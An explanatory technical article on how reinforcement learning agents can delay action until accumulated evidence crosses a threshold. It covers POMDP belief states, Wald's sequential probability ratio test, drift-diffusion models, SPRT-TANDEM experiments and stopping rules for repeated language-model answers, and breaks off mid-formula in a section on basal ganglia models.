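# Evidence Thresholds in Reinforcement Learning: How an Agent Can Delay Action Until It Is Sure Enough

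## Why reinforcement learning agents act at every step, and what it means to wait

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. In the standard design, the agent picks an action at every time step, however little it knows at that moment. With an evidence threshold, the agent adds up what its observations indicate about each option and acts only when the total for one option is high enough. The agent is slower and gives up some reward by waiting, but it makes fewer mistakes, which matters most where a mistake is permanent.

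### States, rewards and policies

Suppose a gas pipe feeds a chemical reactor, and a controller can close the valve on the pipe. Once a second, a noisy gas detector returns either "alarm" or "clear". It returns "alarm" 80% of the time when the pipe is leaking and 20% of the time when it isn't. Suppose also that there is a 10% chance that the pipe is leaking, that a leak neither starts nor stops while the controller is running, and that the detector's errors are independent from one second to the next. Closing the valve stops a leak, but if there is no leak, it cuts off the reactor's gas and ruins the batch inside.

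The controller is the agent, and everything outside it is the environment. The state is the condition of the environment that matters for what happens next, here whether the pipe leaks. An observation is what the agent receives at each step, here a single reading. The agent responds with an action, and the environment returns a reward, a number that scores the step. The designer sets the rewards, for example minus 100 for closing the valve on a sound pipe and minus 1 for every second that gas escapes. A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose an action from what it has observed. The value of a state under a policy is the expected total reward from that state onward if the agent follows the policy. The agent learns by changing its policy to increase this expected total.

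Most agents value later rewards less than early ones. They multiply a reward k steps ahead by γ^k, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, and maximize the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, called the return. In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), with γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if the agent reaches it in 15 steps and 0.84 if it takes 17. Spending two more steps gathering evidence therefore lowers the reward's value by about 2%. The discount factor can also be read as a chance of 1 − γ that the interaction ends at the next step. In another of Murphy's examples, an agent with γ = 0.95 and steps of a tenth of a second plans roughly two seconds ahead. Evidence that takes a minute to gather is worth almost nothing to such an agent.

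### Why one observation is not enough

The simplest mathematical model of such problems is the Markov decision process, in which the agent observes the state directly, and the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. Such an agent has no reason to wait for more information about the state. The valve controller does have a reason to wait because it receives only noisy readings, which make its problem a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP).

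*Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) gives the standard account of acting in a POMDP. Its example is a robot that moves around an office building and whose sensors sometimes register a corridor as a corner. If the robot chooses each action from its latest observation alone, it does the same thing in all places that look alike. Adding some randomness to its choices helps a little, because it will then sometimes pick a good action by luck. To do well, it needs to remember what it has seen and done.

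Kaelbling and colleagues represent that memory as a belief state, which assigns a probability to every possible state of the world. After each observation, the agent updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule. It multiplies the old probability of each state by the probability of the new observation in that state, then rescales the results to sum to one. If the state can change between observations, the agent works out where its last action may have led before updating. The valve controller starts with a 10% belief in a leak. One alarm raises this to 31%, a second to 64%, a third to 88% and a fourth to 97%, while each "clear" reading cancels the effect of one alarm.

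The fourth alarm is the same signal as the first, but the controller should respond to it differently. Closing the valve after the first alarm has a 69% chance of ruining a good batch, an expected loss of 69 points. After the fourth, the expected loss is about 3 points. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that an agent should not keep only the most probable state in memory, because it has to account for how uncertain it is. After two alarms, for example, a leak is already the more likely explanation, but closing the valve still has an expected loss of 36 points.

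In theory, the belief state is all the memory an agent needs, since more detail about the past would not improve its decisions. But calculating it requires known probabilities, and even with these, Murphy calls the exact solution "wildly intractable" in general. Practitioners usually substitute a recurrent network, a neural network that carries an internal memory from one time step to the next, and train it to store useful information there.

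### The no-op, and inaction as the default

Even with memory, a reinforcement learning agent typically has to choose an action at every step. Its policy network gives each available action a probability, and the agent draws one action according to those probabilities. The agent can wait only if the designer includes an explicit "do nothing" action, called a no-op. To keep waiting, it must choose the no-op again at each step.

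When an agent chooses again at every step, small chances of acting add up quickly. A valve controller that chooses "do nothing" with probability 0.9 every second has only a 35% chance of still waiting after ten seconds. At the start of training, when the network may split its probability evenly between "close" and "do nothing", that chance is 1 in 1,024. The agent therefore almost never waits long, so it has little opportunity to learn the reward for doing so.

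Agarwal, Kumar V and colleagues (2018), in *Better Safe than Sorry*, object that the no-op treats acting as the default, when in most real situations an agent should do nothing unless it has a reason to act. They also suspect that recurrent networks have difficulty switching abruptly from waiting to acting. Suppose the agent should choose the no-op for ten observations, then commit at the eleventh by taking the action that ends the decision. The eleventh observation may be identical to the tenth, so the switch has to come entirely from the network's internal memory. Neural networks compute continuous functions, which makes it hard for them to learn an abrupt change of output without any change of input. This is a hypothesis about why the paper's recurrent agent failed on noisy tasks, and it was not tested separately from other possible causes.

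An alternative is a network that has no output for waiting and simply waits until some option has gathered enough evidence. This puts the "burden of proof" on acting. In principle, a recurrent policy with a no-op could behave in exactly the same way by learning to keep a running total of the evidence and stay still until the total was large. The case for making waiting the built-in default therefore depends on how easily an agent learns to be patient and on what it does while it is still unsure.

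In *Timing is Everything*, Mguni, Sootla and colleagues (2022) separate the decision to act from the choice of action in a different way. They observe that a standard agent has to search its entire set of actions in every state to discover that doing nothing is best. In their system, one policy proposes an action and a second policy, which has only two outputs, allows or blocks it. The second policy blocks actions that cost more than they bring in, counting expenses such as transaction fees, fuel, or wear on machinery. Doubt about the state plays no part, because the agent in their model observes the state, so an agent of this kind has no protection against a misleading sensor, even if it is highly selective about when it acts.

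### Delaying, declining and asking for help

An agent abstains when it does not act on its task at a given moment. It can delay, decline, or ask for help, and these options have quite different consequences for it.

An agent delays a decision so that it can observe more. If the valve controller waits another second, it gets another reading and uses it to update its belief. Waiting is worthwhile only if the next observation carries new information. If the detector has jammed on "alarm", more readings add nothing to the first.

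An agent declines when it permanently abstains from acting on a given case. A controller that declines leaves the valve as it is and stops considering whether to change it. It learns nothing by declining and gains only protection from its own wrong action, which depends on inaction being harmless. The controller loses no points by declining if the pipe is sound, but if the pipe is leaking, gas keeps escaping and the controller loses a point every second.

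When the agent asks for help, it passes the decision to a person or to a more capable system. The valve controller might call an operator, who walks to the pipe with a handheld meter. The operator can settle the question with information that the fixed detector could not supply, however many readings it took. The POMDP framework treats asking as an ordinary action with its own penalty. Kaelbling and colleagues note that a robot that stops to ask questions arrives later or uses more energy, but one that drives on without asking may crash in a dead end.

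*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that can check at any step what a mentor would do. The agent can then avoid a disastrous action without ever having tried it, which it could not learn to do by trial and error alone. How well the agent does depends on the quality of the mentor, who need not be optimal. The paper therefore defines regret as the reward the agent loses compared with the mentor. It proves that, under certain assumptions, the agent can come close to the mentor's performance while asking for help less and less often.

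### Mistakes that later actions cannot undo

An irreversible action is one whose effects later actions cannot undo. A Markov decision process is ergodic if, from any state, some policy leads to any other state. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) describes this informally as being able to recover eventually from any mistake. An irreversible action breaks this condition because no policy leads back to the state the agent was in before. The paper's example is a robot helicopter, which cannot recover on its own after a crash.

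Many actions carry only some risk of such an outcome. Moldovan and Abbeel consider a guaranteed way back too strict a requirement, since an unlucky run of events can nearly always break a physical system. They instead require that whenever someone recalls the agent, it can return to its starting point with at least a chosen probability.

Whether an action is irreversible also depends on who can undo it. *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (2023) deals with learning with costly resets, where a human operator can correct mistakes that a robot cannot. *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an agent that can request a limited number of human interventions when it is stuck in an irreversible state. If the gas valve locks when it closes and a technician has to release it, closing it is irreversible for the controller but only expensive for the plant. No one can recover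 the ruined batch. If the escaping gas might ignite, waiting may be irreversible too.

Ordinary trial-and-error learning largely ignores the risk of errors that an agent cannot recover from. An agent has to try actions to find out which are good, and many exploration methods steer it toward states it has rarely visited. This does no harm in a simulator, where the environment resets after a crash and the agent uses the bad result to do better next time. Plaut and colleagues observe that nearly all of learning theory also assumes that the agent can recover from any error, so its mathematical guarantees depend on good performance later making up for early losses. That assumption fails for a self-driving car, which cannot make up for a crash by driving well afterwards.

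Averaging rewards over separate trips can hide the risk of a permanent loss. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) describes a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses one point per time step. A direct route takes 10 steps but passes through a crowd, where the robot has a 1% chance of being destroyed on each trip. A safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route earns about 89 points per trip on average and the safe one 80, so an agent that scores each trip separately prefers the direct route. Yet a robot that always takes that route completes an average of 99 deliveries before it is destroyed, after which it earns nothing.

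Baumann and colleagues take the example as a warning against using expected reward as an objective, because an average over many robots does not describe what happens to any one of them. In this case, though, the error comes mostly from counting reward over too short a period. If the designer adds up expected reward over the robot's whole working life, the safe route has the higher total from the 23rd trip onward. Discounting can bring the error back, because an agent that values each trip at less than about 92% of the one before it will still choose the route through the crowd. A designer who wants a cautious agent therefore has to check how far ahead it counts its losses, as well as how large the penalty for a mistake is.

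### The working parts of an agent that waits

An agent that waits for proof needs to compute, from each observation, a number that measures how strongly it favors one option over the others. This number is called evidence. For the valve, each alarm can count as +1 in favor of closing and each "clear" reading as −1. The accumulator is the running total of the evidence for each option since the decision began. If there is only one action to decide on, one total that can rise and fall is enough. The threshold is the level that this total, or the confidence computed from it, must reach before the agent acts. With the detector described above, a total of +4 corresponds to the 97% belief in a leak.

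The last part is the reward lost for each further step of delay, whether through a penalty, a discount or a deadline. If the controller closes the valve at a total of +1 and otherwise keeps watching indefinitely, it will eventually shut down one sound pipe in four, compared with one in 256 at a threshold of +4. But at the higher threshold, a real leak runs for 6.7 seconds on average before the valve closes, instead of 1.7, so at one point per second the controller loses five more points per leak.

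## Measuring evidence and adding it up

The valve controller can score an alarm as +1 and a "clear" reading as −1 because its detector is equally reliable in both directions. Many sensors are not. Suppose a smoke detector sounds in 60% of checks when there is a fire and in 1% when there is none. Its alarm is strong evidence of a fire, but its silence is only weak evidence against one. An agent with such a sensor needs Bayes' rule to put the two on a common scale.

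### From Bayes' rule to a running total

Take two hypotheses, H1 (the pipe leaks) and H0 (the pipe is sound). The posterior is the probability of a hypothesis given everything observed so far. After an observation x, Bayes' rule gives

P(H1 | x) = P(x | H1) · P(H1) / P(x)

and the same formula with H0 in place of H1. Dividing the first by the second removes P(x) and leaves

P(H1 | x) / P(H0 | x) = [P(x | H1) / P(x | H0)] · [P(H1) / P(H0)].

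The left side is the posterior odds, and the last factor is the prior odds. The factor between them, the likelihood ratio, measures how many times more probable the observation is under H1 than under H0. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the log posterior odds equal the log prior odds plus the log-likelihood ratio.

The log-likelihood ratio is the standard measure of evidence. It is positive when the observation favors H1, negative when it favors H0, and zero when the observation is equally probable under both. With natural logarithms, an alarm from the valve detector gives log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 and a "clear" reading gives −1.39, so the controller's scores of +1 and −1 were log-likelihood ratios in units of 1.39. For the smoke detector, an alarm gives log(0.60/0.01) = 4.09 and silence gives log(0.40/0.99) = −0.91, so it takes five silent checks to outweigh one alarm.

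If the observations are independent given the hypothesis, as the valve detector's errors are, the probability of a whole series is the product of the probabilities of its members. The log-likelihood ratio of the series is then the sum of the individual ones, so an accumulator can simply add them. The valve controller starts with log odds of log(1/9) = −2.20 for a leak. Four alarms add 5.55, which brings the log odds to 3.35, equivalent to a 97% belief in a leak.

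If the observations are not independent, a sum still gives the right answer, but each term must be conditioned on the observations before it. The second term becomes log[P(x₂ | x₁, H1) / P(x₂ | x₁, H0)], which is only the evidence that x₂ adds to x₁.

### Wald's sequential test

In 1945 the statistician Abraham Wald published a rule for deciding when such a total is large enough, the sequential probability ratio test. Alan Turing independently developed an equivalent method in the same decade. The test has four steps:

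1. Choose two tolerable error rates: a, the chance of accepting H1 when H0 is true, and b, the chance of accepting H0 when H1 is true.
2. Place an upper threshold at log((1 − b)/a) and a lower one, which is negative, at log(b/(1 − a)).
3. Start the total at zero and add the log-likelihood ratio of each new observation.
4. Accept H1 if the total reaches the upper threshold and H0 if it reaches the lower one. Otherwise, observe again.

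For the valve, accepting H1 means closing it, and accepting H0 means declining to close it. Between the thresholds the controller delays.

The formulas for the thresholds follow from a short argument. Suppose the test accepts H1 once the likelihood ratio reaches some number A. Every series of observations that ends there is at least A times as probable under H1 as under H0. The probability of accepting H1 is the sum of the probabilities of all these series, so it must also be at least A times as large under H1, where it is 1 − b, as under H0, where it is a. Therefore A can be at most (1 − b)/a, and Wald set it equal to that. Because the last observation usually carries the total somewhat past the threshold, the true error rates tend to be lower than the chosen ones. At worst they are slightly higher. If a and b are both 1%, neither true rate can exceed 1.01%.

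These thresholds do not account for the prior, so the share of actions that are mistakes can be higher than the chosen error rate. With both error rates set to 1%, the thresholds are ±4.60, and the valve controller needs four more alarms than "clear" readings before it acts. It rarely closes a sound pipe, but sound pipes outnumber leaking ones by nine to one, so 3.4% of its closures are mistakes.

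A designer who wants to limit the share of mistaken closures has to set the thresholds on the posterior. *Sequential Sampling for Binary Classification* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) gives the conversion: to hold the posterior error at α, the upper threshold is log((1 − α)/α) minus the log prior odds, and the lower one is −log((1 − α)/α) minus the log prior odds. At α = 1%, the controller needs a net lead of five alarms to close the valve but only two "clear" readings to leave it alone. Choosing α is a separate problem that depends on how harmful an error is compared with a delay.

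In 1948 Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved that, among all tests whose error rates are no higher than a and b, the sequential probability ratio test needs the fewest observations on average, both when H1 is true and when H0 is true. This result assumes that the observations are independent and come from one fixed distribution under each hypothesis, that the agent knows both distributions exactly, and that there is no deadline (Ebihara, Miyagawa and colleagues, 2020, *Sequential Density Ratio Estimation for Simultaneous Optimization of Speed and Accuracy*).

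Ebihara and colleagues point out that the bounds on the error rates also hold for dependent observations, provided the agent computes the ratio for the series as a whole. Independence mainly makes that ratio easy to compute and guarantees that the test will end. For dependent observations, a weaker form of the optimality result holds in the limit as the permitted error rates approach zero.

### How many readings a decision takes

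Suppose a sensor is right 85% of the time, whichever hypothesis is true, and the agent tolerates a 1% error rate in each direction. Each reading adds or subtracts log(0.85/0.15) = 1.73 from the running total of evidence. The threshold is log(0.99/0.01) = 4.60, which equals 2.65 readings, so the agent needs three more readings for one hypothesis than for the other.

The average number of readings depends on how fast the total grows. If H1 is true, the total finishes near the upper threshold with probability 1 − b and near the lower one with probability b. Its average final value is also the average number of readings times the average evidence per reading, I. Ignoring any overshoot past the thresholds, this gives

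average number of readings = [(1 − b) · log((1 − b)/a) − b · log((1 − a)/b)] / I.

The numerator here is 4.50. Since 85% of readings add 1.73 and 15% subtract it, I is 1.21, and the formula gives an average of 3.7 readings. But the agent can't take a fraction of a reading, so it has to wait for a lead of three. The exact average is then 4.2 readings, and the error rate is 0.55%.

With a sensor that is right 55% of the time, each reading is worth only 0.20 and the average gain is 0.02, so the formula gives about 224 readings. This sensor's edge over a coin flip is 5 percentage points, one seventh of the first sensor's 35, but it needs about 60 times as many readings to reach the same confidence. For weak sensors, the number of readings grows roughly with the inverse square of the edge.

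An agent that takes a fixed number of readings from the 85% sensor and goes with the majority needs nine for an error rate of 0.56%. The sequential agent has almost the same error rate with fewer than half as many readings on average, because it stops early when the readings agree and continues only when they conflict. The proportion of readings saved grows as the permitted error rate falls. For Gaussian noise, the sequential test's average length is 42% of the fixed test's at a 1% error rate, and Ebihara and colleagues show that it falls to a quarter as the permitted error rate approaches zero.

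With the 85% sensor, raising the required lead by one reading adds only about 1.4 readings on average and divides the odds of an error by 5.7. A particular run may be much longer than average, which is a problem for any agent that has to act by a certain time.

### The drift-diffusion model

Many sensors return a number instead of one of two signals. Suppose each observation x is a true signal, +m under H1 and −m under H0, plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation s. The log-likelihood ratio of x is then 2mx/s², so the agent multiplies each reading by a constant and adds the result to the total. On average, the total moves toward the correct threshold by 2m²/s² per reading.

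As the readings become more frequent and each carries less evidence, the total turns into a continuous path with a steady drift and random jitter. This is the drift-diffusion model, which psychologists use to explain how quickly and accurately people make simple choices. A continuous path cannot jump past a threshold, so Wald's approximations become exact. With thresholds at +h and −h, the error rate is 1/(1 + e^h), and the average decision time is (h/v) · tanh(h/2), where v is the average evidence per unit of time. Doubling h from 2.3 to 4.6 lowers the error rate from 9% to 1% and makes the average decision take 2.4 times as long.

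Some evidence suggests that animal brains compute something similar. Ebihara and colleagues describe a 2002 experiment in which Roitman and Shadlen recorded neurons in monkeys' parietal cortex while the monkeys judged which way a cloud of dots was moving. The neurons' firing rates climbed as the evidence came in and were almost the same at the moment of decision whether the monkey had been fast or slow, as we would expect if it decided when the rate reached a fixed threshold. In 2015, Kira and colleagues showed monkeys shapes that each favored one choice by a known amount, and found that firing rates were proportional to the log-likelihood ratio. Neuroscientists still disagree about whether the firing rates of single neurons climb gradually or only the average over many neurons does.

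### More than two options

With several options, the agent can compute a log-likelihood ratio for every pair. *The Power of Log-Sum-Exp* (Miyagawa and Ebihara, 2021) arranges these ratios in a matrix whose entry for options k and l is the evidence for k over l. The agent stops when one option leads every other by at least the threshold, so it only has to compare the leading option with the runner-up. If the threshold is 3 and the leading option is ahead of one option by 5 but another by only 2.5, the agent keeps observing.

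This multi-option test is optimal only in the limit of very low error rates. Its threshold is also harder to set than with two options, because the probabilities of the other options add up. A lead of 4.60 means 99% confidence with two equally likely options, but only 92% with ten when the leader is ahead of each of the other nine by that amount.

### Training a network to estimate the evidence

So far, the agent has needed to know how probable each observation is under each hypothesis. An engineer can measure these probabilities for a gas detector, but nobody can write down the two distributions for a video frame with tens of thousands of pixels. However, the agent needs only their ratio, which it can estimate using a trained classifier. The classifier outputs a posterior probability for each class, and by Bayes' rule, subtracting the log prior odds from the log posterior odds gives the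 log-likelihood ratio.

Ebihara and colleagues' SPRT-TANDEM applies this relation to video. Successive frames resemble each other, so adding up the full evidence from each would count much of it repeatedly. For each new frame, the network instead computes the log posterior odds from the latest N + 1 frames, then from the same frames without the newest, and adds the difference to the total. This difference is the evidence that the newest frame adds to the N before it. With N = 0, the system treats the frames as independent. During training, one part of the loss function trains the posteriors, and another pushes the accumulated ratio computed from them toward the correct class.

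The tests used three two-class problems. In Nosaic MNIST, a handwritten digit emerges from noise over 20 frames, and the system must decide whether it is odd or even. Clips from the UCF101 collection show people either walking on their hands or doing handstand push-ups. The third dataset, Spoofing in the Wild (SiW), contains videos of live faces and of attempts to fool a face-recognition system. The main baselines were two recurrent networks, LSTM-s and LSTM-m, which answer after a fixed number of frames. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the two classes, for SPRT-TANDEM with N = 10.

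| Dataset | Average frames used | SPRT-TANDEM | LSTM-m | LSTM-s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nosaic MNIST | 2 | 93.8 | 88.7 | 89.0 |
| Nosaic MNIST | 5 | 99.4 | 97.6 | 97.9 |
| Nosaic MNIST | 19 | 99.5 | 99.5 | 99.5 |
| UCF101 | 2 | 94.4 | 93.1 | 90.9 |
| UCF101 | 10 | 96.2 | 94.3 | 93.8 |
| UCF101 | 25 | 97.1 | 95.9 | 95.9 |
| SiW | 2 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.8 |

The advantage is largest when the system has to decide early, and on Nosaic MNIST it disappears once every model sees nearly all the frames. The UCF101 result is less certain because the test set has only 105 clips, so a single clip can shift the result by about a percentage point. On SiW, all three models are close to perfect after two frames.

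Another baseline, EARLIEST, is a recurrent network that uses reinforcement learning to learn when to stop watching. At each frame it randomly halts or continues, with a learned probability. On Nosaic MNIST it scored 97.5% after an average of 4.4 frames, while SPRT-TANDEM scored 99.2% after the same average number of frames. Ebihara and colleagues suggest that the instability of deep reinforcement learning may explain the gap. The random choice might also contribute, since small chances of halting add up over many frames, as they do for an agent with a no-op. EARLIEST also fixes its balance between speed and accuracy during training, whereas SPRT-TANDEM's operator can change the threshold without retraining.

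To isolate the effect of stopping flexibly, Ebihara and colleagues also ran the same trained network with a fixed number of frames. As the theory predicts, the fixed-length version needed more frames to reach the same accuracy.

Miyagawa and Ebihara extended the method to many classes in MSPRT-TANDEM. They found that loss functions designed for two classes often generalized poorly or made training diverge, because one badly estimated ratio can dominate the rest. Their replacement is the logarithm of one plus a sum over the wrong classes, where each term is e raised to minus the evidence for the right class over that wrong class. The wrong class with the least evidence against it contributes most to the sum, so training concentrates on it. They proved that minimizing this loss recovers the true ratios as the training data grows without limit, provided the network can represent them. The loss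 function in SPRT-TANDEM had no such guarantee.

Miyagawa and Ebihara tested the system on UCF101, on HMDB51, another collection of human actions, and on two ten-digit versions of the noisy-digit task. The harder version shows 100 frames, each with only 15 of its 784 pixels intact, and people cannot read any of the videos. MSPRT-TANDEM made fewer errors than LSTM-s, LSTM-m, EARLIEST and a fixed-length test that used its own ratios, again mostly when it had seen few frames. They also found that the subtraction in the original formula can pull the network's training in contradictory directions, so in some of these experiments they used a variant that computes the evidence from the latest N + 1 frames alone instead of keeping a running total.

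Ebihara and colleagues also observed that their estimated totals tended to level off, especially when N was large. In theory, the total should keep growing as long as observations keep coming, and so eventually cross any threshold. The leveling off did little harm in the experiments because the system dropped its thresholds to zero at the last frame, which forced an answer. An agent without a deadline could wait forever if its total leveled off below its threshold.

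### When the total is wrong

Double counting is the easiest mistake to make with an accumulator. Suppose the 85% sensor takes a new reading every three seconds, but the agent polls it every second and counts each reading three times. The first three polls always agree, so the total reaches 5.20, past the threshold of 4.60, and the agent acts with a calculated confidence of 99.5%. But it has seen only one reading, so its error rate is 15% rather than the calculated 0.55%.

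Raising the threshold reduces errors much less than the agent calculates. If it waits for a net lead of six, it calculates an error rate of 0.003%, but those six polls contain only two real readings, so the true rate is 3%. The correct formula avoids this problem. Once the agent has the first copy of a reading, the second is certain under either hypothesis, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and it adds zero to the total.

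Most correlated observations are partial copies, which are harder to spot. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) uses a common rule of thumb, in which N observations whose errors have an average correlation of ρ count as N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones. At ρ = 0.3, eight observations count as 2.6. Collecting more can never raise the total above 1/ρ, or 3.3.

In the video experiments, ignoring correlation reduced accuracy surprisingly little. On Nosaic MNIST, the version of SPRT-TANDEM that treated frames as independent scored 92.4% after two frames, against 94.3% for the version that took all earlier frames into account, and after ten frames the two were equally accurate. But these experiments measured speed and accuracy at many thresholds, which can hide the effect of double counting. If double counting triples every total, for example, tripling the threshold cancels the error exactly. Choosing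 a threshold by testing on realistic data also corrects for such an error, but calculating it from Wald's formula does not.

The formula also fails if the ratios are wrong. Suppose a sensor is rated at 85% but has degraded to 65%. An agent that still waits for a net lead of three will be wrong 13.5% of the time. If the sensor fails completely and returns "leak" or "sound" at random, the agent still reaches a lead of three, after nine readings on average. It then acts with a calculated confidence of 99.5% and is wrong half the time. A threshold on accumulated evidence therefore protects against noise that the designer has measured correctly, but not against errors in the measurement.

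Inputs unlike the training data can do even more harm, since a single one may outweigh all the other evidence. With the Gaussian sensor, whose signals are +1 and −1 and whose noise has a standard deviation of 1, a reading x adds 2x units of evidence. If a short circuit produces a reading of 10, that reading adds 20 units, equivalent to odds of almost 500 million to one for H1. Yet 10 is nine standard deviations from what H1 predicts, so such a reading almost never occurs under either hypothesis. The ratio shows only which hypothesis fits the reading better. To detect that neither fits, an agent has to check how probable the observation is in absolute terms, which a network trained only to estimate ratios does not compute. A cruder safeguard is to cap the evidence that any one observation can contribute.

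### Asking a language model until its answers agree

A language model can also serve as a noisy sensor when it answers the same question several times with some randomness in each attempt. The usual method, self-consistency, takes the most common of a fixed number of answers. Newer methods stop sampling as soon as one answer is far enough ahead.

Huang, Ma and Zhou (2026), in *Optimal Bayesian Stopping for Efficient Inference of Consistent LLM Answers*, query one model repeatedly until the posterior probability of the leading answer passes a threshold. With two possible answers, their rule reduces to Wald's. If the model gives its usual answer 85% of the time and the permitted error is 1%, the agent stops once one answer leads by three. With more possible answers, the exact calculation quickly becomes too slow, but they prove that tracking only the two most frequent answers and lumping the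 rest together is nearly as good.

Their method requires knowing roughly how the model's answers are distributed, for instance from earlier questions. An older rule doesn't require this information, but it can be badly miscalibrated. In a simulation where the most common of eight answers had a 50% share, the older rule, set to 70% confidence, always stopped after one answer and found the most common one only 50.4% of the time. As *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* (2026) describes, the rule initially treats every possible share for the leading answer as equally likely, then calculates the probability that the share is above one half. After a single answer, that probability is already 75%, so the rule stops. At a 99% setting, the older rule was too cautious and took 44 answers on average, while Huang and colleagues' method took 18 and still found the most common answer 99.2% of the time.

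These percentages are the chance of finding the model's most common answer, which may be wrong. On a set of commonsense questions, with the confidence level at 99%, the stopping rules identified the most common answer at least 98.6% of the time for each of three models, but the answers were correct only 86% to 90% of the time. *CITE* (2026) has the same limitation, since it bounds the chance of wrongly certifying an answer as the model's most common one. Its bound holds no matter when the agent stops, and the agent doesn't have to know the possible answers in advance.

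When a model answers the same question repeatedly, each answer is a fresh draw from its distribution of answers to that question. The answers are therefore independent evidence of what the model usually answers, but not of the truth, because whatever makes the question hard for the model affects every attempt.

Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions with 85% average accuracy. If it is 85% likely to be right on every question, waiting for a net lead of three gives an error rate of 0.55%, as for the sensor. Now suppose it is 93.3% likely to be right on nine questions in ten but only 10% likely on the tenth, where it repeats a popular misconception. Its average accuracy is still 85%, but the same rule now gets almost all of those tenth questions wrong, and the overall error rate is 10%. Raising the threshold doesn't correct these errors, because it makes the agent more certain of the misconception.

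Real models behave more like the second case. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) measured how often two wrong answers to the same question match. Althoubi ran two sizes of the Qwen3 model on five benchmarks, with eight attempts per question, and changed only whether the model reasoned step by step. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions with four options, wrong answers would match a third of the time if they were spread evenly over the three wrong options. The smaller model's wrong answers matched 65% of the time without reasoning and 77% with it. Reasoning raised the figure in all ten comparisons.

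Reasoning also reduced the share of questions on which fewer than half of the model's attempts were correct, from 37% to 14%. Althoubi finds that the two effects roughly cancel in the overall benefit of voting. An agent that waits for agreement therefore faces fewer questions on which the model is usually wrong, but gets less warning on those that remain. In work that Althoubi cites, Ding (2026) found GPT-4.1 wrong on 48% of the GPQA-Diamond questions where more than 80% of its answers agreed. That figure is only a rough guide, because it comes from runs by students who did not record the exact model version.

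*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) takes a more favorable view, arguing that errors in repeated answers are closer to independent than to fully correlated. Its evidence is that voting raised accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems by 17.9 percentage points, which would be impossible if every attempt failed together. This is good evidence that voting removes many errors, but poor evidence that the remaining errors are as rare as the accumulated total implies, because voting removes scattered errors and leaves consistent ones.

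Li and colleagues study an agent that can put a yes-or-no question to any of several models and adds up the log-likelihood ratios of the answers until the total crosses a boundary. Each ratio depends on the model's record. If a model accepts 95% of correct solutions and rejects 60% of incorrect ones, its "correct" adds log(0.95/0.40) = 0.87 to the total and its "incorrect" adds log(0.05/0.60) = −2.48. They prove that when the permitted error is very low, the agent needs at most two models to come close to the lowest possible cost, one that is efficient at confirming "correct" and one that is efficient at confirming "incorrect". At each step it consults the model suited to the answer that the evidence currently favors.

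The proof assumes that each answer depends only on the truth and on which model gives it, so asking one model the same question ten times yields ten independent pieces of evidence. Li and colleagues measured how accurately 18 models judged solutions to university mathematics problems, then simulated repeated answers as independent draws with those accuracies. Their experiment therefore shows how much the method saves if repeated answers are independent, but doesn't test whether they are.

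Attempts to make the answers more informative have had mixed results. Althoubi tested weighting each answer by a measure of the model's confidence, so that stronger evidence would count for more. Across 280 combinations of weighting method, model and benchmark, none reliably beat a plain majority vote. For one measure, the probability that the model assigned to its own answer, a higher value indicated a correct answer with reasoning off but a wrong one with reasoning on. *Model Capability Dominates* examined giving each attempt a different strategy, such as trying small cases first or working backwards, and concluded that this does not work on competition mathematics.

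*Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* reports better results from varying the method more. The model solves each problem once by reasoning in text and once by writing a program. The agent treats agreement between the two as much stronger evidence than agreement between two attempts of the same kind, because an arithmetic slip in the text is unlikely to recur in the program. But if the model misreads the problem, both solutions may contain the same mistake.

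## A network that acts only when one option's evidence crosses a threshold

An agent can use Wald's test to decide when to stop observing only if the amount of evidence each observation carries is already known. A reinforcement learning agent usually has to learn this from its rewards. Agarwal and colleagues built a network to do so. It has a module that adds up evidence and acts only when one option is far enough ahead, in place of the usual output layer, which picks an action at every step. In a guessing game with ten options, the full network earned much more than a conventional recurrent agent at moderate noise levels. At the highest noise level, it did worse than an agent that guesses immediately.

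### The accumulator module

At each time step, the module works as follows:

1. It converts the observation into an evidence vector κ, which has one number for each available action.
2. It adds each number to the accumulator for that action. The total νᵢ is all the evidence for action i since the episode began.
3. It converts the totals into preferences with the softmax function, ρᵢ = exp(νᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(νⱼ). The preferences are all positive and sum to one.
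4. If the preference for some action exceeds the threshold τ, the agent takes that action. Otherwise, it does nothing and receives another observation.

Suppose there are three actions and the threshold is 0.9. If the totals are 3, 0 and 0, the first action has a preference of 0.91 and the agent takes it. If the totals are 3, 3 and 0, the first two actions each have a preference of 0.49 and the agent keeps waiting, even though the first action has as much evidence as before. The preferences depend only on the differences between totals, so adding the same amount to every total doesn't change them.

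If all options start out equally likely, and the evidence for each option is the log probability of the observation given that the option is right, then the preference ρᵢ is the posterior probability of option i. In that case, the module carries out a version of Wald's test for several options. But the network is not constrained to keep the evidence on this scale, and in the experiments it was often far from it.

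### Competing pathways in the brain

Agarwal and colleagues took the design from models of the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain that help select movements. At rest, their output neurons constantly inhibit the brain's movement centers, so the body stays still by default. In the classic account, a direct pathway lifts this inhibition for a particular action and an indirect pathway strengthens it. A hyperdirect pathway can also suppress all actions at once, for example when a person reaching for a cookie notices a spider on it.

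Bogacz and Gurney (2007), in *The Basal Ganglia and Cortex Implement Optimal Decision Making Between Alternative Actions*, proposed that this circuit computes the logarithm of each option's posterior:

Lᵢ = yᵢ − log Σₖ exp(yₖ),

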